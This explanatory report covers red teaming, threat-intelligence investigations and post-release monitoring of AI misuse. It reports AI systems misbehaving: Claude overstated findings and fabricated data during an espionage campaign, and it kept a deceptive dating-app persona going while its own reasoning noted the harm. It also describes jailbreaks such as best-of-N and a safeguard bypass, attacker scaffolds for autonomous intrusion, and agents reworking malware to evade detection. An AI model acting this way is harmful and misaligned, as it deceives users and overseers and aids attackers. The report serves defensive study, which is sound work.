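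As with capability tests, a red team's failure to find anything is stronger evidence of safety if the team had advantages that real attackers lack, such as OpenAI's access to Astra's reasoning. Even then, many amateurs who share what they learn may find something the team missed.

### Would another team get the same result?

Bengio and colleagues also report doubts about whether red teaming produces reliable and reproducible results. Who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and what access the model has to tools can all change what they find. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *Safety by Measurement* that even seemingly trivial differences in a prompt's format can change a model's performance.

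Individual failures are easier to reproduce than the amount of effort it took to find them. OpenAI asks its outside testers for a full record of each attack so that its staff can repeat it. If the attack works again, the weakness is real, even if the testers found it by luck. AISI's figure of six hours is less reliable, because a second team might have needed two hours or twenty. Nobody can check the figure by repeating the search on the product once the company has fixed it.

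Shared rules would make red-team results easier to compare. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that lists attacks a leading model should withstand, all of which at least one developer already defends against. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. If two teams use the same attacks and the same definition of success, differences in their results are more likely to reflect the models. However, developers can prepare for the specific attacks on a fixed list. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret, which makes preparation harder but stops outsiders from fully checking its results.

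Independent teams bring different methods and reduce the risk that a company will look only where it expects to do well. But they need access from the company to search thoroughly, and the firms that tested Astra had long-standing relationships with OpenAI. Those relationships give testers detailed knowledge of the safeguards, though they may also give them a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

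Researchers without such a relationship can struggle even to report a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outsiders have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem. A weakness that an outsider finds may therefore stay open even though the company could fix it.

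Automated attackers are most useful for testing at scale. They can run the same search on every new version of a product, and a developer can repeat the search often enough to see how much the results vary by chance. They are less useful for finding failures that depend on things outside the model, such as a customer sharing a password. Someone also has to specify what they should look for. A program that searches for forbidden biology answers could run for 200,000 hours without revealing that an attacker can get the same help through a vetted customer's stolen account.

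## What do investigators learn from real attackers?

Red teams imitate criminals and spies, while threat intelligence analysts investigate real ones, using account records, hacked computers and material the attackers left exposed on the internet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its products since it began publishing its findings in February 2024. Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. These reports are the main public evidence of who uses AI to cause harm and how, and nearly all of it comes from companies describing misuse of their own products.

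### From a lead to a case

An investigation often starts when an automated detector flags an account, but the lead can also come from another company or a victim. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in, so Google's analysts can study hacked networks as well as misuse of the company's own Gemini models. Other leads come from attackers' carelessness. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's analysts found an attacker's server open to outsiders, with more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets on it.

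Investigators then look for other accounts and machines in the same operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese, which is typical of mainland China rather than Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

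Analysts reconstruct the operation by sorting the users' requests into stages of an attack, often with the ATT&CK catalogue, and looking for matching events elsewhere. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini to search for particular email addresses and account details, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Without the phishing campaign, analysts might have mistaken the requests for research.

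Attribution means deciding who was responsible for an attack. Analysts usually attach a level of confidence to their answer, because attackers can share tools or plant false clues. They may also have to work out whether the attacker used AI. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not believe that the model was Gemini. Their confidence is an expert judgement, and the report gives no error rate for such judgements.

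Investigators then try to disrupt the operation by banning accounts, warning victims and telling the authorities. In the May case, Google worked with the software's maker, and Google's analysts think this may have stopped the criminals from using the flaw. A ban achieves less if the attacker can open a new account or switch to another company's model.

Investigators can also publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers. Other organisations can search their own records for them and may discover that they were victims too.

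Developers use what they learn from real attackers to improve their tests and safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google DeepMind used the February findings to strengthen both the classifiers that detect misuse and the model itself. Test designers can also use such cases. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, chose attack types from more than 12,000 attempts at misuse.

### A year of banned accounts

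Investigators need many cases to learn how common a method is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. It summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

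| What the users sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with tools they could prepare before an attack. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network. They averaged a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and this technique was the best marker of a high score. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues say it gives such activities the highest risk weight per actor.

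The study also casts doubt on two signs that analysts traditionally use to judge how dangerous an attacker is. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the other parts of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in them.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. Suppose, for example, that 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk accounts are active in each half-year. Investigators first catch 20% of each kind, which gives them 180 low-risk and 20 high-risk accounts, so 10% of the accounts they see are high-risk.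 A new detector then raises the catch rate for high-risk accounts to 60%. Investigators now see 180 low-risk and 60 high-risk accounts, so the high-risk share rises to 25% even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Anthropic added detectors during the second half of the study. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company introduced new classifiers after an espionage case it disclosed in November 2025. The percentage of accounts above a cut-off can also jump when many accounts are just below it and their scores rise by a few points.

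The techniques changed much less than the ratings. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and the most common ones stayed much the same. Searches for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent and automated removal of data 6.2%, while requests for help with developing capabilities fell by 12%. These figures suggest a modest shift from preparing attacks towards carrying them out, but they do not show that the number of dangerous attackers grew by 70%.

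### Why the risk score adds its parts

Anthropic's score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues instead add the three parts. In this simplified example with invented numbers, each part is worth up to 10 points.

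| Case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner with no bad intent ends up with dangerous malware | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| A criminal gets moderate help with a moderate theft | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

If investigators ranked cases by the product, they would ignore the first two, even though the model produced something dangerous in both. Ranking by the sum keeps all three on the list, which makes sense for a team that has to decide which accounts to examine first and wants to catch an attacker before there is a victim.

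The drawback is that the score cannot predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Skill at writing malware raises an attacker's score even when there is no way into the target. In that case, the risk formula of Murray and colleagues would give a zero chance of success. A score of 60 also does not mean twice the expected damage of a score of 30, so adding up the scores of all 832 accounts would not estimate the harm they did.

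### The espionage case that technique counts missed

The highest-scoring attacker in the study was a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and announced the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

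GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, and stood out because of the scaffold that the attackers built around the model. They connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools so that it could run them itself, read the results and decide what to do next. The scaffold also divided the attack into small tasks, tracked progress and carried results from one session to the next. A list of techniques would not have distinguished GTG-1002 from other accounts. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which Guru and colleagues found comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

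ATT&CK has entries for the individual actions but none for an AI system that links them together without waiting for a person. A capability test that scores skills one at a time can miss this too. AISI's simulated networks are closer to a real attack because the model has to complete a long sequence of actions, but AISI chooses the scaffold. The GTG-1002 attackers chose their own scaffold and could keep improving it between targets.

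Outside specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers the dispute over how much the AI did alone. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the story "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated it. Anthropic itself wrote that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. This was a serious weakness in the operation, because an attacker who has to check such claims still needs time and some skill.

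SC Media pointed out that the attackers breached only a handful of the 30 targets, roughly 10–17%. Good defences or the limits of the AI system could explain this. Nobody can say whether the rate is low without knowing how often a human team would have broken into the same organisations. SC Media also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time.

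The most practical complaint, made in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, is that Anthropic published no indicators. Other organisations therefore could not check whether the same group had attacked them, or test Anthropic's account against their own records. Investigators sometimes have reasons to withhold such details, but readers then have to take the company's word for what happened.

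### From experiments to automated attacks

Google's 2026 reports draw on different evidence, so they allow a partial comparison. In February, three months after Anthropic's announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state hackers or propaganda teams gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. State-backed groups mostly used Gemini for coding, research on targets and known flaws, and work after a break-in. Some were becoming interested in AI agents.

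By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw. It had also analysed a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

The September report describes a faster and more complete operation. Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. The attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, compromising thousands of them. Google had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security.

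Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. One of the operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic found the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. AI agents handled much of the work, from setting up phishing sites to sorting stolen data, and the human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

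The agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If so, they altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Defenders have traditionally relied on new detections to slow attackers down by forcing them to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders, but adds that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". The company has shown that one group automated the changes to its malware, but has not measured how much longer the group stayed hidden as a result.

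On 16 November, Google reported in another edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that its analysts had found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The program analyses software updates to identify the flaws they fix, then attacks systems that have not installed them. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that this was the first time Google had identified attackers who automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involvement. The operator appeared to be targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server also held data stolen from victims.

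Google said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because GTG-1002's operators still gave instructions. In the cases that Anthropic reported in 2026, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Even exploit_agent may have automated only the break-in and left people to decide what to do with the access. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Investigators can test that forecast between mid-February and mid-May 2027.

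Attackers are using more automation, but not necessarily for new kinds of attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that most attackers still go after known, unrepaired flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the tools are fast rather than stealthy and leave plenty of traces for defenders, though Google expects them to become harder to spot.

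This increase in speed and scale does not fit easily with Murray and colleagues' finding that attempts per attacker were never the largest source of extra damage. However, their simulated experts judged the AI available in October 2025, before most of these cases.

### Several models and ordinary tools

Attackers rarely depend on a single AI product. OpenAI found in February 2026 that they typically combine AI with conventional tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of an operation. Google's reports include similar examples from cyberattacks. One Chinese espionage group could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write attack code and phishing messages, according to Help Net Security.

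OpenAI's main example is a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines.

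The sequence is unusually informative because it shows what an attacker did after a refusal. The refusal denied the user ChatGPT's help with the plan, which a red team would have counted as a success for the safeguard. But it did not stop the campaign, so ChatGPT's help probably had little marginal value for this user. The campaign still achieved little. OpenAI found posts with almost no engagement, although the user's reports suggested that platforms had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days.

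In another case, a user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven short posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts on X. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A persuasion test would have rated the six posts much alike, but the size of each account's existing audience seems to have mattered far more than the quality of the text.

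OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's 2026 cases point to a larger change, in which small groups run operations that previously needed many specialists. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the companies looked at different harms and different users. OpenAI's February report is mostly about scams and propaganda, which can be limited by distribution and staff. Network intrusion is more often limited by a shortage of skilled labour, which an agent can supply.

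### How far to trust the reports

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. The 832 accounts are a broader collection, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so an attacker who left a long record was more likely to appear than one who asked two careful questions. Since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, the sample may represent people who work with agents better than other misusers.

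The sample also doesn't show what fraction of all attackers use AI, or how many people misused Claude without being banned. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist said that all attackers probably use AI in some way. If he is right, finding AI in an attack is no longer evidence that it made the difference. Investigators have no control group, so a company that reports uplift in a real case is comparing the operation with its own estimate of what the attackers could have done without AI.

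Each company mainly sees activity on its own platform. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had separately investigated the same attacker, who seemed to be using both companies' models. Either company alone could have mistaken part of the operation for the whole. Attackers who run a model on their own machines, or on hacked ones, leave no record with a developer. ITPro reports that Google learned of one such case, in which a Chinese group hosted a model in compromised cloud systems during a campaign against American medical facilities.

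None of Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do for an attacker. Limited access to Mythos models may also explain the absence of cases, or some attackers may have hidden their use well enough to avoid being caught. The cases therefore show what attackers do with less capable models and are poor evidence of how much damage a frontier model without safeguards would cause.

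Attackers' own statements need similar care. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that may have made thousands of dollars a day. The figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. The Chinese progress reports have the same weakness, since staff have a reason to exaggerate their work to superiors.

The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. An alarming report can support the case for buying AI defences and advertise how capable a model is. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* notes that Google contributes to the problem by developing Gemini and also works to detect and stop attackers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, and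 the company has an obvious stake in both subjects. But OpenAI rated the second campaign in the lowest category of impact and said that neither had gained much genuine attention, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make the threat look large.

Outside checks remain uncommon, though they have improved since the GTG-1002 announcement. Anthropic published indicators for GTG-20006, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods of theft in July 2026. Verizon's annual report on data breaches included some results from the 832-account study, but it doesn't independently confirm them because the data came from Anthropic. The best-supported finding is that attackers now use AI agents in real intrusions, because Google's analysts have seen this in hacked networks and on attackers' servers as well as in AI accounts. The share of the work that AI did in any one case and the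 growth rate of dangerous misuse are much less certain.

### Intentions and methods nobody specified

Threat intelligence can supply direct evidence of attackers' goals, which benchmarks can't reveal and which testers and threat modellers otherwise have to assume. Some of the romance-scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The workers also asked for daily reports that assigned each victim an amount to extract in a final payment. In GTG-20006, the operators repeatedly stole from drone manufacturers, which showed what information they valued.

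Investigators also find methods that a test designer would be unlikely to include. GTG-20006 compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. A test that started from the intended victim's own network would have missed that route. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed demonstrations of how to exploit them appeared online, according to NTN24. AI models had probably written most of them. Working through these files took defenders time while they searched for real attacks, even when the code did not work.

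Real cases can also correct the threat model's list of bottlenecks. Evaluators normally pay for all the computing a test needs, so their results barely reflect the cost of access. Help Net Security reports that Google considers the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid paying by breaking into a company's cloud account and running AI there, which in some of Mandiant's cases cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day. A threat modeller who had assumed that a poorly funded group couldn't afford an expensive attack would need to reconsider.

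Developers can turn such findings into tests. AISI's range The Last Ones had no active defenders, so a model never had to recover after a security product recognised its tools. The GTG-20006 case gives testers a reason to include that situation in a future range and measure how often the model recovers, how long it takes and whether a defender notices in the meantime.

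## What can be seen only after release?

Before release, only staff, testers and selected partners use a model. Monitoring teams can see what everyone else does with it only once it is released.

### From a request to a ban

The earliest check takes place during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a user's requests and the model's output and block anything that looks like a harmful task. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model open to the general public when it was released in June 2026. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build the biology classifier by writing rules about what to allow and block, then training it on examples that follow those rules.

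Developers can also look for signals inside the model. A probe, which is a small classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while processing text, may detect a dangerous subject even when the user has disguised the wording. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and another program can check that text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

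In one case Anthropic describes, Claude's reasoning sometimes revealed more than its replies. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing product. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

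Some misuse shows up only in an account's history. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that judges each request alone might block 299 versions and miss the 300th, but software that compares the requests can detect that one user keeps asking for the same forbidden thing.

People then review what the software has flagged. For business customers of Anthropic's most capable models, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A reviewer may dismiss the flag or pass the case to investigators. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry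 out the proposed research, which would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but staff investigated anyway. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

The developer can respond by acting on individual accounts or by changing the safeguard itself, which affects every user. Anthropic sometimes asks users to prove their identity and bans those who fail. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI will suspend a ChatGPT user for 24 hours after flagging an attempt to get sexual material involving children. Repeated violations can lead to closure of the account and a report to the police.

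### Why most alarms are false

As an invented example, suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second, more careful review then keeps 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
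|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 900 | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| Second review | 720 | about 100 | about 88% |

The detector clears 99.9% of innocent accounts, but about 92% of the accounts it flags are innocent, because innocent accounts outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. The second review removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears 180 malicious accounts. The detector never flagged another 100, so 280 malicious accounts are missed in total. If the company bans every account that is still flagged after the review, about 100 innocent customers lose their accounts.

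In the first row, catching more of the attackers would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector flagged all 1,000, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, with the catch rate still at 90%, would raise that share to about 47%.

OpenAI reported an improvement of this second kind in its image classifier for child sexual abuse material. Kumari reports that in early internal tests, the new classifier reduced the number of images that needed review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flagged image was therefore about 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9 times as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the likelihood about doubled.

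A developer can also choose to block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones, or the reverse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and said at the time that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and research that could be used for both good and harm. The announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests now get through, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from looser rules.

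More false alarms are tolerable when the response to each one does little harm. A patient who asks about a blood test and is wrongly flagged loses little if a slightly weaker model answers instead. A company that wrongly loses its account may have to stop work, so banning an account requires much stronger evidence than blocking a request.

### 151 million exchanges

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, and it is a standard method when the owner of the stronger model agrees. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, distilled Claude without permission. It describes this as the largest copying campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Outsiders can't verify the attribution without the account records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping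 competitors from copying its models.

Many of the requests were for software engineering and other long tasks, with an added instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, which a genuine customer could also ask for. At its peak the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, which one firm's automated coding tools might also produce. The pattern becomes clear only when someone looks at the accounts together. Thousands of them used the same fixed instruction, and many had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through household internet lines.

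After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. This is difficult because different organisations rent access from the same networks. Anthropic found that some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers.

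Copying matters for safety because the new model lacks Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that the new model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. A monitor that searched only for dangerous topics would therefore miss most of the campaign.

### Evidence outside the logs

In the dating-app case, Anthropic could count messages and personas, but the victims and payment companies know how much money people lost. Complaints to banks, app stores and the police may be the only sign of such harm, especially when each conversation looks like harmless role play.

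Users also notice problems that misuse detectors aren't designed to find. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits on the model's capabilities. Anthropic reversed the limits a day after the launch. Its monitoring would not have been expected to flag them, because Anthropic had introduced them deliberately.

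Incident databases collect reports of harm from the press and the public, so they can include cases involving different companies' products. They are poor evidence of how often a harm occurs, because someone has to notice it, connect it with AI and report it. A rise in entries may also reflect more press coverage or new reporting laws. The databases are better evidence that a type of harm has occurred.

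### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An outside report led the US government to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private firms had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

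The government learned of the report, and on 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

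The suspension was therefore based on a weakness in the safeguards, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It also argued that the technique added no marginal risk, because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same material. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

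A government official might reply that a method that works on a minor task could also work on a dangerous one, and that nobody could rule this out within three days. But according to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so the public can't judge how strong the government's reasons were. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

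Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of flagging more innocent coding requests. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
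- how easily someone could obtain the technique

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion no matter how easy it was to use. An agreed scale would at least have given the company and the government the same measurements to argue about.

### Requests that serve attack and defence

A thief and a security team testing a patch may ask for the same exploit, so a developer can check who the user is as well as what the request contains.

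Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains how the company does this with a later model, which comes in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but requests to write exploits or to test a system by attacking it go to less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gives approved defenders certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. A similar programme covers the life sciences.

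Two of Anthropic's biology cases show why it thinks classifiers are not enough. In both, researchers were studying and redesigning toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or to poisons. The classifier allowed most of this work, as Anthropic intended, because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

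Vetting has weaknesses too. Passwords can be stolen, and a job at a real institute doesn't show what the research is for. The people behind the chikungunya application were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Vetting also excludes some defenders. At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a hospital security team in another country had to use a weaker model, while attackers there could target the same vulnerable software.

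### Too late, too scattered or never recorded

Harm can occur before anyone reads the alert. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the alert the next morning can help the victim recover but can't prevent the break-in. In another case, attackers used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks. Such misuse is hard to spot because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

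Attackers can also spread a task across accounts and companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model for suggested replies and a third for profile pictures. The platform in the chikungunya case sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies in both cases, but it could do so only after discovering the operation. It also banned the platform's accounts, but the operator returned within days.

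AI companies keep no record of some exchanges. Many banks, hospitals and law firms have had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company checks each exchange and then discards it. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It can keep flagged material for longer. Thirty days is enough to detect a burst of jailbreak attempts, but state hackers may work for years, and the company could delete most records of a slow campaign before flagging any of it.

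Keeping more data puts other users' confidential information at risk. Prompts can contain medical histories, legal advice and plans for unreleased products, and a stored copy can leak even if no reviewer ever opens it. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, said the 30-day rule made its models difficult to use.

### Searching for patterns without reading the messages

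OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with systems that search stored conversations automatically without letting their staff read them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing. Either the customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

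Anthropic's version also leaves the data with the customer, but the alerts go to the customer's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A bank's reviewers may already have permission to read confidential material that outsiders are not allowed to see. But the bank must also find people to work through the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If those alerts are like the invented detector's, more than nine in ten will be false.

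This arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It offers less protection when the customer is the wrongdoer, such as the operator of a covert reselling platform, because an alert would only warn them. Connecting accounts across several customers may also be harder when each customer holds its own records. OpenAI's signal partly addresses the problem of malicious customers, but staff who know only that an alert was severe may struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

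Outsiders also need a way to check the privacy claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could check them until the company published its technical paper. Private Safety Processing does not cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which never had zero data retention.

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic had argued that sophisticated misuse can be detected only in stored data, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker monitoring of those customers. This may be a reasonable risk with well-known banks, but the arrangement relies on choosing customers carefully rather than on detecting misuse.

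### Measuring misuse

Of these activities, only monitoring can measure how often people misuse a model, and doing so requires knowing what share of malicious accounts is caught as well as how many are banned. In the invented example, staff confirm 720 malicious accounts. If they know that the detector and the reviewers together catch 72% (0.9 × 0.8), they can estimate the total as 720 ÷ 0.72 = 1,000. If the true catch rate were 36%, the estimate would be 2,000.

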